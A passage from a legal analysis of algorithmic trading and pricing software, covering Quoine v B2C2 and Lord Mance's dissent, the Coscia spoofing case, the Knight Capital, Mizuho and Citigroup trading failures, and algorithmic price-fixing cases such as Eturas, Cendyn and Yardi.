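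The other important piece of evidence was an email Boonen sent to Quoine's support team at 6.15 a.m. on 20 April: "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that this proved he knew the trades were a mistake. The majority said the email could not show what he knew before the trades, because he wrote it afterwards. If anything, the majority thought the email helped him, because a man who had set a trap would hardly have reacted that way.

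### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, thought the email was the most important document in the case, and found it curious that the trial judge had not mentioned it. He agreed that there had been no mistake about a term at common law, since both programs had worked as intended. But he would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity.

Lord Mance asked whether any reasonable trader who knew about the trades and the state of the market could have thought they resulted from anything but a serious error. Boonen had recognised the error as soon as he looked. In Lord Mance's view, it did not matter that no human was watching at midnight, because computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He also argued that Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, because a court would face the same problem if a mouse had chewed through the cable to the Quoter and no one was at fault.

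Lord Mance thought the majority's test excluded market conditions at the time of the trades, which judges normally consider in a case of mistake. Nobody suggested that the market price of ether had really changed that night. Under the majority's test this hardly matters, because the programmer could have imagined, months earlier, a crisis in which the price of the trades made sense.

The majority answered that the parties had agreed to trade without seeing the terms first. They could have bargained for a right to review each deal but had not, and a court should not give them one afterwards. Lord Mance replied that the law helps people who make mistakes even though they could avoid most of them by drafting better contracts.

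Lord Mance's rule gives the better result on these facts, but it is harder to apply to smaller errors. Almost anyone can see that 250 times the market price is a mistake, but traders might disagree about three times the price on a volatile day. They also need to know quickly whether a deal will stand, because they often resell what they have bought. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance dealt with this by treating the trades as voidable, so that a court could refuse to undo them if that would harm an innocent buyer.

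### An owner who finds out overnight

Suppose an employee at another firm misplaces the decimal point in a price, and at 1 a.m. a trading program begins buying at a hundredth of the market rate. The program's owner gets an alert at 3 a.m., sees what has happened and goes back to bed, and the program keeps buying until 6 a.m.

| Trades | The majority's rule | Lord Mance's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 a.m., before the alert | Stand, unless the programmer wrote the program to exploit such errors | Voidable, because any reasonable trader would see the error |
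| 3 to 6 a.m., after the owner reads the alert | Void, because the owner knew of the mistake and let the program continue | Also invalid, because the owner knew |
| 3 to 6 a.m., if the owner sees an alert and avoids opening it | Void if the owner suspected the truth, otherwise uncertain | Voidable |

Under the majority's rule, the owner would have done better to switch off the alerts. B2C2's two founders monitored trading only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. GMT, which was legitimate, but a firm with staff on duty all night could lose its profit because of what they learned. Under Lord Mance's rule, inattention brings no such advantage, because the owner could also lose the profit from the early trades.

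The majority's rule also gives less protection when the exchange breaks down than when someone types a wrong price. In *Quoine*, the majority held that Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken only in assuming that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term. On that reasoning, an owner who learned of a similar breakdown at 3 a.m. and let the program run might keep the profit at common law, as the silent company did in the shipping case. The judges left open whether equity would help the other party.

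### Programs that learn

Boonen had typed the number 10 into his code, so the court could ask him why he chose it. A program that has learned to trade from past data may contain no such number. Its developers choose the data, the goal and some limits, and the program calculates the price using thousands or millions of numerical settings that nobody chose individually. If a court asked why the program had offered a particular price, the developers might not know.

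The trial judge limited his rule to deterministic programs and said the law would have to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, a later article on Singapore law, discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract and no human is involved at the time.

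Whether a program is deterministic is not a very good guide to whether its programmer's knowledge should count. A trained neural network can give the same output every time for the same input, and its developers may still be unable to predict that output. A program that picks a price at random between 9 and 11 is not deterministic, but anyone can see what range its prices will fall in. The Singapore Court of Appeal also described B2C2's software as unable to develop its own responses to changing conditions. That description is more relevant, because the programmer's knowledge is useful evidence only when the programmer decided how the program would respond.

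If courts applied the majority's test unchanged to a learning system, the firm using the system would nearly always win, because nobody would have known that a particular offer could attract only mistaken buyers. Low and Mik had similarly warned that looking strictly for knowledge at the moment of contracting would put anyone who used an ordinary trading program beyond the reach of the doctrine.

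One solution is to consider what the person running the system knew, since the majority's test already includes that person. They may know from earlier trades that the system tends to profit from other people's errors, even without knowing how. The trial judge quoted Lord Briggs, who said in a 2018 UK Supreme Court patent case that courts already know how to identify the governing mind of a corporation and could do the same for robots. Under this approach, a court might consider what the managers who approved the system or kept it running knew, and the firm's test results and internal reports would then matter more than its code.

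Lord Mance's test would need less adaptation, because a court can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of the deal without finding out how the program arrived at it. He wrote that the law must adapt to algorithms and artificial intelligence, which is probably the best argument for his approach, but no other judge in the case joined him. The majority preferred small adjustments to existing law and left any larger redesign to legislators.

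### Instructions to a programmer

In *Quoine*, the programmer was also a director of the firm that profited from the trades. Often, though, a client hires someone else to write the program, and a court that considered only the programmer's knowledge could miss the relevant knowledge held by the client.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit heard the criminal appeal of a trader who had commissioned two programs to trade commodity futures and used them to make $1.4 million over about ten weeks in 2011. The government charged him with fraud and with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. Prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended when the orders went out, even though the programs placed and cancelled them in fractions of a second.

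The scheme created a false impression of supply or demand. In one example, Coscia offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. His program then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and another trader accepted his offer. Next, the program offered 184 contracts for sale to push the price down, and bought five back more cheaply. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second.

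The programmer, Jeremiah Park, told the jury that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park had designed the large orders to avoid completion. The program cancelled them after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as anyone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017), Judge Kenneth Ripple said at the appeal hearing that Park's evidence was critical to showing what Coscia intended.

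The trading records supported Park. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders accepted about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-speed traders' large orders. Coscia said that his orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them. When investigators asked him why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

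The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction, saying that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing but that the jury could rely on all of it together. In August 2025 the same court rejected an appeal by three former JPMorgan traders in *United States v. Smith*, confirming that spoofing is fraud (Quinn Emanuel, *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, 2025).

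Coscia's cancellation rules and Boonen's fallback price were both written into code in advance, but they differed greatly as evidence. Boonen's software needed some price to keep running, so his choice had an innocent explanation. It is hard to think of an honest reason for Coscia's program to place a very large order and withdraw it as soon as someone began to accept it. A court can learn a good deal from a program's rules by asking what purpose would explain them, and instructions such as Coscia's can confirm the answer.

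### Promises about a trading system

An investor who loses money through an AI trading system may have a claim for misrepresentation, which does not depend on why the system made a particular trade. In *Tyndaris v VWM*, a London case, an investment manager sued a client for unpaid fees, and the client counterclaimed that the manager had misled it about what its AI trading system could do. The parties settled, so no judge decided whether the manager's statements were false or what it knew when it made them.

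In a case like this, the court would compare what the seller said about the system with what the seller knew or should have known at the time. Past performance, tests and internal doubts would be relevant, and the seller would gain little by showing that nobody could have predicted the trade that lost the money. The investor would still have to prove that it had relied on the seller's promises. Sophisticated investors often agree by contract that they have not relied on any, which can make such a claim difficult even when the sales pitch was careless.

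## What testing and controls would have revealed: trading system failures

The judges in *Quoine* had to decide what the other party knew about a mistake, so they did not need to ask whether a careful exchange would have noticed that its own trading program had stopped. In a negligence claim or a regulator's case, the main dispute is often whether a careful firm would have noticed the problem. The plaintiff or regulator argues that the firm left out a check that a careful firm would have made, and that this check would have revealed the problem in time.

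Knight Capital, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and Citigroup all faced this argument after expensive failures. Judges decided the Tokyo case, while Knight and Citigroup settled with regulators.

### When a firm owes a check

Omitting a check is careless only if the check was worth making. To judge that, American lawyers often use a formula that federal judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under this formula, a firm must take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size.

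Suppose it costs $500 to have a second technician check a software release. Without the check, one release in 10,000 will go wrong and cost other people $50 million. The expected loss is $5,000 per release, ten times the cost of the check, so the firm has a duty to do the check. Even if the technician would catch only half of the faults, the check would prevent an average of $2,500 in losses per release. A full rehearsal costing $200,000 per release would not be worth it, even if it caught every fault.

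These numbers are invented, and in practice P is usually a guess. If one release in a million goes wrong, the expected loss is only $50, and the firm does not have to run even the $500 check.

Hindsight bias can lead people to treat P as 1 after an accident, because the loss has happened. The $200,000 rehearsal then looks clearly worth its cost, as would almost any precaution costing less than $50 million. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that courts can slip into circular reasoning, in which an accident is taken as proof that somebody left out a precaution, and the missing precaution as proof of negligence. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because experts often cannot reconstruct how the system failed, so a court has little evidence except the outcome.

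Courts can avoid this by looking for evidence of P and B from before the accident, such as earlier faults, warnings, and checks the firm already made elsewhere.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces its failure back nine years. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its staff moved the function that counted completed shares, which determined when Power Peg would stop, but did not retest Power Peg.

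In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the code, and nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened at 9.30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

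The SEC named three checks that could have prevented Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure. A second technician could have noticed that one server lacked the new code, staff could have monitored the emails reporting an error, and a retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped sending orders once the original order was filled.

The check by a second technician is the most convincing of the three. It would have been simple, and other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, so the firm knew why they mattered. The emails show that the information had reached Knight, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because a defence lawyer would ask how many other automated messages those employees received each day and how many of them mattered.

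The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would have been more useful than any of the three, because it would have caught a runaway router whatever the cause. The comparison also avoids the question of whether anyone could have foreseen old code on one server, since a firm that sends orders automatically should expect that it might some day send too many.

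Knight had already received a warning of this more general kind. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC said that Knight had limited its responses to preventing "the exact problem at hand" from recurring. The courts in *Hughes* and *Doughty* faced the same choice between narrow and broad descriptions, and Knight's narrow description left it exposed to bad orders from its other systems.

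The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers with direct access to the markets must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked the limit to any control that would stop trading.

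The SEC therefore did not have to prove that Knight should have foreseen the Power Peg failure. It found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the accident. It called the violation wilful, which in American securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule.

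### Mizuho Securities v. Tokyo Stock Exchange

On 8 December 2005 a client asked the broker Mizuho Securities to sell one share in J-Com, a staffing company making its stock market debut, for ¥610,000. A Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, though J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares. The screen displayed the warning "Beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice to continue. Mizuho later argued that the same warning would have appeared for the correct order. If so, the warning was a poor sign of a mistake.

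The law professor Sumida, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, gives a timeline from the judgment:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | The order reaches the exchange |
| About 9:28 | Exchange staff notice it and suspect a mistake |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho tries to cancel, and the system wrongly replies that the order is complete |
| 9:33:25 | Mizuho has now sold 43,535 shares, three times as many as exist |
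| 9:35:43 | Mizuho begins buying the shares itself to use up the order |
| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange phones to say that it has decided to halt trading |

Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion and sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion. The Tokyo District Court awarded about ¥10.7 billion in 2009, and the Tokyo High Court upheld that amount in July 2013. The High Court considered the bug and the failure to halt trading separately and reached opposite conclusions on them.

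The exchange had bought its system from the developer Fujitsu. According to seminar slides by 十亀 (2013), *みずほ証券対東証控訴審*, Fujitsu introduced the bug in February 2000 while correcting another fault, and did not notice it when reviewing the correction. The exchange held 18 general tests and three rehearsals around that time, but the tests after the correction did not reveal the bug. It prevented an order from being cancelled only when several unusual conditions coincided. For example, the company had to be newly listed and still without an opening price, and the order had to be huge and outside the permitted price range.

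The obvious check was a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a program changes to see whether the change has broken anything. According to 東城's seminar paper on the first judgment, *ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (2010), the District Court blamed the exchange partly for not confirming this test. Sumida attributes that court's award to the failure to halt trading.

The High Court held that the exchange had broken its contract by supplying a system that could not process the cancellation. Software faults are foreseeable in general, and hiring a reputable developer did not excuse the exchange. But under the contract the exchange was liable only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, which Mizuho had to prove. The lawyer 松島 explains in *みずほ証券株式会社 vs株式会社東京証券取引所* (2013) that the court required the harm to have been easy to foresee and avoid.

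Each side submitted expert reports on how easy the bug was to find. The judges were wary of hindsight, and took into account that Mizuho's experts already knew the cause when they wrote their reports. They also noted that the system had run for more than five years without a similar fault, and that the bug appeared only under a combination of conditions. They could not decide between the experts, so Mizuho failed to prove gross negligence.

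Law professor 弥永 (2013), in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, praises the court's caution but asks whether a defendant should escape liability merely by finding an expert who will say that a bug was hard to detect. He also doubts that poor testing was excusable if brokers often make this kind of typing mistake. That criticism is fair, because the system had to handle cancellations of mistaken orders, and a mistaken order may well be very large and absurdly priced. But five years of use by every broker on the exchange had not revealed the bug, which suggests that ordinary tests might also have missed it.

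Two Japanese rulings on ordinary negligence, both in the slides by 十亀, show how a system's history affects whether a court treats its failure as foreseeable. In 2008 the Tokyo District Court held a currency broker liable when an overloaded system failed to close a customer's losing position. The broker had suffered several similar outages around the same time, so the court did not accept that the failure was unpredictable. In 2009 the Chiba District Court cleared an airline whose check-in system had failed. The system had worked since 1988, and the fault depended on a time limit expiring within a gap of 0.00016 seconds.

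The High Court was much stricter about the failure to halt J-Com trading. Because the exchange's power to halt trading existed to protect investors, the exchange had a duty to use it. By 9:33:30 staff could easily have seen that something was badly wrong, because the order was for 42 times as many shares as existed and buyers could no longer receive what they had bought. Allowing time for approval and about a minute for the halt itself, the court decided that trading should have stopped by 9:35 and that the exchange was grossly negligent after that.

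A firm can therefore escape liability for a hidden fault and still be liable for its response once the effects are obvious. Nobody needed to know about the bug to see that trading should stop. The exchange lacked a procedure for halting trading quickly when a broker couldn't cancel an order. Its staff instead followed a manual that required them to ask the broker to cancel, and some worried that a halt would deprive others of the chance to trade.

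About ¥15 billion of the loss came after 9:35. The court reduced the compensation for this part by 30% because Mizuho's employee had ignored the warning and Mizuho had no limit based on the number of shares issued and no second person to check orders that set off a warning. 弥永 objects that nobody would reduce a patient's compensation for a doctor's mistake just because the patient had caused the original injury. Sumida finds it unclear why the duty arose at exactly 9:35, a time that excluded most of the loss.

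A simpler control, rejecting any order for more shares than the company had issued, might have prevented the accident. Mizuho argued that the exchange should have had safeguards of this sort, but the court left their design largely to the exchange's expert judgement. The exchange had no limit on price or quantity and relied on brokers to catch their own mistakes. That looks careless under the Hand formula, because such a limit seems inexpensive and typing errors are common, but the judges were deciding a claim for gross negligence and did not apply the formula.

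### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. A data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price of each unit and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader was expecting that number and continued.

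According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. A soft block on the basket's total value should have displayed the amount, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the total "cannot be found". A final box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

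| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| In the original basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the next system, CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after sending them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had dropped by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million.

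The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA said such a block in London would have stopped every order. London also had a hard block on orders that were too large compared with a share's normal daily trading, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart. If it had covered CitiSmart orders, it would have stopped the basket too.

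Other controls were too loose. The hard block on individual orders applied only above $2 billion, a threshold the bank cut to $250 million after the accident. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 15%. That limit had been 5% until Citigroup raised it during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Two teams should also have noticed the problem. The team that normally monitored these orders was away, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

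New York's block is better evidence against Citigroup than Super Cruise was against Tesla. A rival may have a different product and different reasons for its design, but Citigroup itself had used the block on the same kind of desk for nine years. It could hardly say that the danger was unknown or the block impractical, and it added one in London 11 days after the accident.

The regulators also had evidence that Citigroup had been told its controls were weak. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, lists critical feedback that the Authority gave the firm from 2018 onwards. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks, including in the order system that the London trader later used. They warned that "erroneous orders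 may be executed". Another audit that November found that only 61% of the controls it tested on this type of desk were effective.

Citigroup had actual notice, not just constructive knowledge, that traders might click through warnings and send mistaken orders, although none of these documents shows that anyone had pointed out the missing basket limit in London. The FCA described the breaches as negligent or inadvertent, while the Prudential Regulation Authority said the earlier warnings made them "all the more egregious". Both descriptions can be right, because a firm may know that its controls are poor in general without knowing about a particular gap.

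Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors found, and the regulators credited it for cooperating and improving its controls. But the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) pointed out that the bank had tested its controls one system at a time and never followed an order through all the systems. Such a test could have shown that a huge basket would get through. The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling.

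### How judges and regulators dealt with hindsight

The Tokyo judges dealt with hindsight openly, by giving less weight to opinions formed after the cause was known and by making Mizuho prove its case. The British and American regulators had less need to address it, because their rules already required firms to guard against erroneous orders. Such a rule settles part of the Hand formula before any accident, because the regulator has already decided that the danger is real enough to justify controls. The remaining question is whether the firm's controls were reasonable.

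Hindsight can still affect what a regulator considers reasonable. The FCA said the price limit would have stopped more orders if it had still been 5%. That is true, but a 5% limit might also have interrupted legitimate trading in March 2020, when prices were moving sharply. The better criticism is that nobody reviewed the limit for two years, because it does not depend on hindsight.

Repairs made after an accident show that a precaution was possible, but not that a careful firm would have thought of it earlier. American federal courts generally exclude them as proof of negligence, partly so that firms will not hesitate to make them. The Tokyo District Court, however, counted the currency broker's later upgrades as evidence that its old system had been inadequate.

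Only the Tokyo judgments decided a claim for compensation. No judge tested whether a second technician at Knight or a basket limit at Citigroup would have prevented the losses, or whether the firms owed anything to other traders who lost money. The settled orders can still put other firms on notice. Similarly, the FCA published a report in 2018 telling firms to do more about the risks of trading algorithms, and it later counted that report against Citigroup.

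## What a firm is taken to know when shared software sets its prices

Knight Capital and Citigroup lost money because their systems did things nobody at either firm wanted. Pricing software, by contrast, can harm customers while doing what its owner bought it to do. If every hotel in a town buys the same program and room rates go up, each hotel may be pleased, and the guests may suspect that the hotels raised their prices together.

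Charging more is lawful, so a competition court asks whether the hotels agreed to do so. Because people rarely write such agreements down, most of the evidence is about what each hotel knew of its rivals' use of the program.

### Why competition law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts have long read it to cover only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated the usual descriptions of an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

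Prices can rise together without an agreement between firms. The owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's prices. If each expects the other to match any cut within the hour, neither gains by cutting, and both may keep their prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion. American courts call it conscious parallelism and treat it as lawful because each owner decided independently.

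A plaintiff who can show only parallel prices will lose. The Third Circuit requires additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. These include a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense for a firm competing alone, and more traditional evidence of a conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances.

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, its type determines how much more they must prove. Some agreements, especially those between competitors to fix prices, are illegal per se, meaning that the court presumes they are unreasonable and will not consider arguments that the prices were fair. Judges assess most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition in a particular market against any benefits. This is usually expensive and requires economic experts. Private plaintiffs who win under federal law can recover three times their loss, so both sides contest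 hard which standard applies.

Plaintiffs in cases about shared pricing software usually allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub, and its customers, who each have a contract with it, are the spokes. To prove per se illegal price-fixing, the plaintiff must also prove the rim, which is an agreement among the customers themselves.

### Sellers who agreed first and programmed afterwards

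Knowledge is easiest to prove when people make a deal and then use software to carry it out. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), the Justice Department charged David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had agreed to fix the prices of certain posters and to use particular pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes. Topkins wrote code that made his company's software set prices according to the agreement. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

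In 2016, the British competition authority fined Trod £163,371 over a similar arrangement. Trod and GB eye, two sellers of posters and frames, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used automatic repricing software to keep to the deal. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel. Trod's managing director later accepted a five-year ban from running companies.

The software mattered little to liability in either case, because the sellers' agreement would have been illegal even if they had changed every price by hand. The software made the agreement easier to run and harder to cheat on.

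### The message to Lithuanian travel agencies

*Eturas* (2016), a decision of the EU Court of Justice, involved about 30 travel agencies in Lithuania that sold holidays through the same online booking system and had not clearly agreed to anything. In August 2009 the company that ran the system emailed several agencies, asking them to vote on lowering the online discount from 4%. Two days later it announced through the system's internal mail that discounts would now be capped at 3%, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

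Lithuania's competition authority fined the agencies along with the system's owner. Some agencies said they had never read the message. The Lithuanian court hearing their appeals asked the EU court what it could infer from the message and the agencies' silence.

The EU court treated knowing about the cap and taking part in it as separate questions. Because of the presumption of innocence, proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency knew, or ought to have known, its content. A national court could presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supported it, but it had to give the agency a fair chance to rebut the presumption. The agency could show, for example, that it had not received the message, or had not opened that part of the system until some time later.

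An agency that did know of the message could then be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, which in EU law is cooperation that falls short of a full agreement. It could rebut this by showing that it had:

- publicly distanced itself from the cap, for which a clear objection to the system's administrator could be enough, since it did not know who else had received the message
- reported the cap to the authorities
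- systematically given discounts above 3%.

The result requires more knowledge than ordinary negligence does, where an unread complaint in an inbox may be enough. It is also fairly harsh on an agency that read the message and did nothing. Such an agency learned that its competitors had received the same notice, that the system would enforce the cap, and that the agency itself would benefit. The presumption seems justified, because a firm that honestly objected needed only to send an email.

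### Common tools in American courts

American courts faced a similar problem with cinema tickets in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they make competing cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that a distributor had joined a conspiracy if it knew that the distributors had been invited to act together and it took part.

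The US competition agencies have applied the same reasoning to software. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's review, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that competitors can accept an invitation to act together by signing up with a common provider, even if they never deal with one another directly. They also argued that using a common algorithm can be illegal even when it only recommends a starting price and the competitors' final prices differ.

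The main cases since then involve three software companies. Hotel guests sued over Cendyn's software in *Gibson* (Las Vegas) and *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City). Tenants sued over Yardi's rent software in *Duffy* (federal court in Seattle) and *Mach* (California state court). Tenants and the Justice Department both sued over RealPage's rent software.

| Case | Did the software combine rivals' private data? | Did users know that rivals took part? | Did they follow its prices? | Position in early December 2026 |
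|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gibson* | Plaintiffs did not allege it | Not enough, even if they did | Vendor advertised 90% acceptance | Dismissed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi* | Alleged | Alleged, in detail | Alleged, 90% of the time | Revived on appeal in July 2026 |
| *Duffy* | Alleged, and Yardi denies it | Alleged | Landlords could reject them | Continuing against Yardi and some landlords |
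| *Mach* | No, on the evidence of the source code | Not the issue decided | Not the issue decided | Summary judgment for the defendants |
| RealPage cases | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, 80 to 90% of the time in the tenants' case | Settlements, with no finding of a violation |

#### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (reproduced on FindLaw) in August 2025. The case concerned Cendyn's GuestRev, a program that recommended room prices at least once a day. Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip adopted it one by one over about a decade. Each gave Cendyn private data about its own prices and occupancy, but the plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another.

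The plaintiffs had also abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and argued instead that the individual licences together had pushed prices up. The court rejected this because the licences did not stop any hotel from charging whatever it wanted. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would still have the same reasons to compete.

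The judges added that even if every hotel had known its competitors were using the software, each hotel's own decision to buy it would not be an agreement. They said this "might change" if the plaintiffs had alleged that Cendyn shared confidential information among the hotels. Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026.

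The Atlantic City plaintiffs also sued over Cendyn's software, but alleged much more. They said that it processed each hotel's private, real-time data "along with" its competitors' data, and that each hotel understood this and knew the others did too. The trial judge dismissed the case partly because she did not read the complaint as alleging that Cendyn had pooled the data. The Third Circuit read it differently, and held that she could not expect the plaintiffs to explain how secret software worked before they had any documents about it.

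The plaintiffs' strongest point was that a casino hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because it also makes money when its guests gamble. An ordinary hotel may prefer fewer guests at higher prices. According to the complaint, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The plaintiffs added that a Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Managers needed special permission to override the software's prices, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

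The court concluded that the hotels could keep prices high only if each knew that the others would not undercut it. It went too far in saying "we can think of no other explanation" for this behaviour. According to state figures, rooms produced about 11% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 and about 19% in 2019, so a hotel acting alone might have decided to earn more from the rooms themselves. Price-fixing could also have caused that shift, which is why the case needs evidence. The Hard Rock, a defendant that opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

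Law firms have described the two decisions as a split. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the Atlantic City decision the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. Holland & Knight (2026) says it lowered the bar for plaintiffs. The courts seem to differ in how suspicious they are of such software, but much of the difference comes from what the plaintiffs alleged. The Las Vegas judges had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with one another, while the Atlantic City judges had to decide whether an agreement was plausible.

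The allegations also describe different amounts of knowledge. A hotel that knows its rivals use Cendyn knows only that they bought a popular product. If it also knows that the recommended price reflects their current private data, it has information that competitors would normally hide. And if it knows that they nearly always charge what the software recommends, it can raise its own price with little fear of losing guests. The Third Circuit relied on allegations of all three kinds of knowledge, and distinguished the case from one in which several businesses merely use the same spreadsheet formula.

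The hotels' right to override the software did not defeat the claim. Competitors who agree on prices break the law even if they sometimes cheat, and the court thought the allegation that hotels accepted 90% of the software's prices supported the inference of an agreement. The rate is limited evidence, because a hotel might accept good advice that often without caring what its competitors did. To make it persuasive, the plaintiffs will need to show that managers accepted prices they would have rejected if they had expected competitors to undercut them.

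The judges said expressly that they were not deciding how the software worked, and that the plaintiffs would have a heavier burden later.

#### What source code can prove

In *Duffy*, one of the two Yardi cases, tenants alleged that Yardi exchanged private information with its clients through its program Revenue IQ, and that landlords discussed prices with one another directly, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the claims and held that the alleged conduct would be illegal per se. Wilson Sonsini's *Latest Ruling Relating to Pricing Software Highlights Antitrust Risks* (2024) advised companies in every industry to take legal advice before using pricing software, especially if it draws on competitors' data.

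The parties in *Mach* agreed to first investigate whether Yardi's software used some clients' pricing data to make recommendations to others, and Yardi handed over its source code. In October 2025 the court granted summary judgment to Yardi and the landlords, relying on evidence from Yardi that it called "critical". Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the ruling as the first at summary judgment on algorithmic price-fixing claims. Yardi (2025) said the ruling confirmed that Revenue IQ "does not, and by design cannot" use clients' confidential prices to make recommendations.

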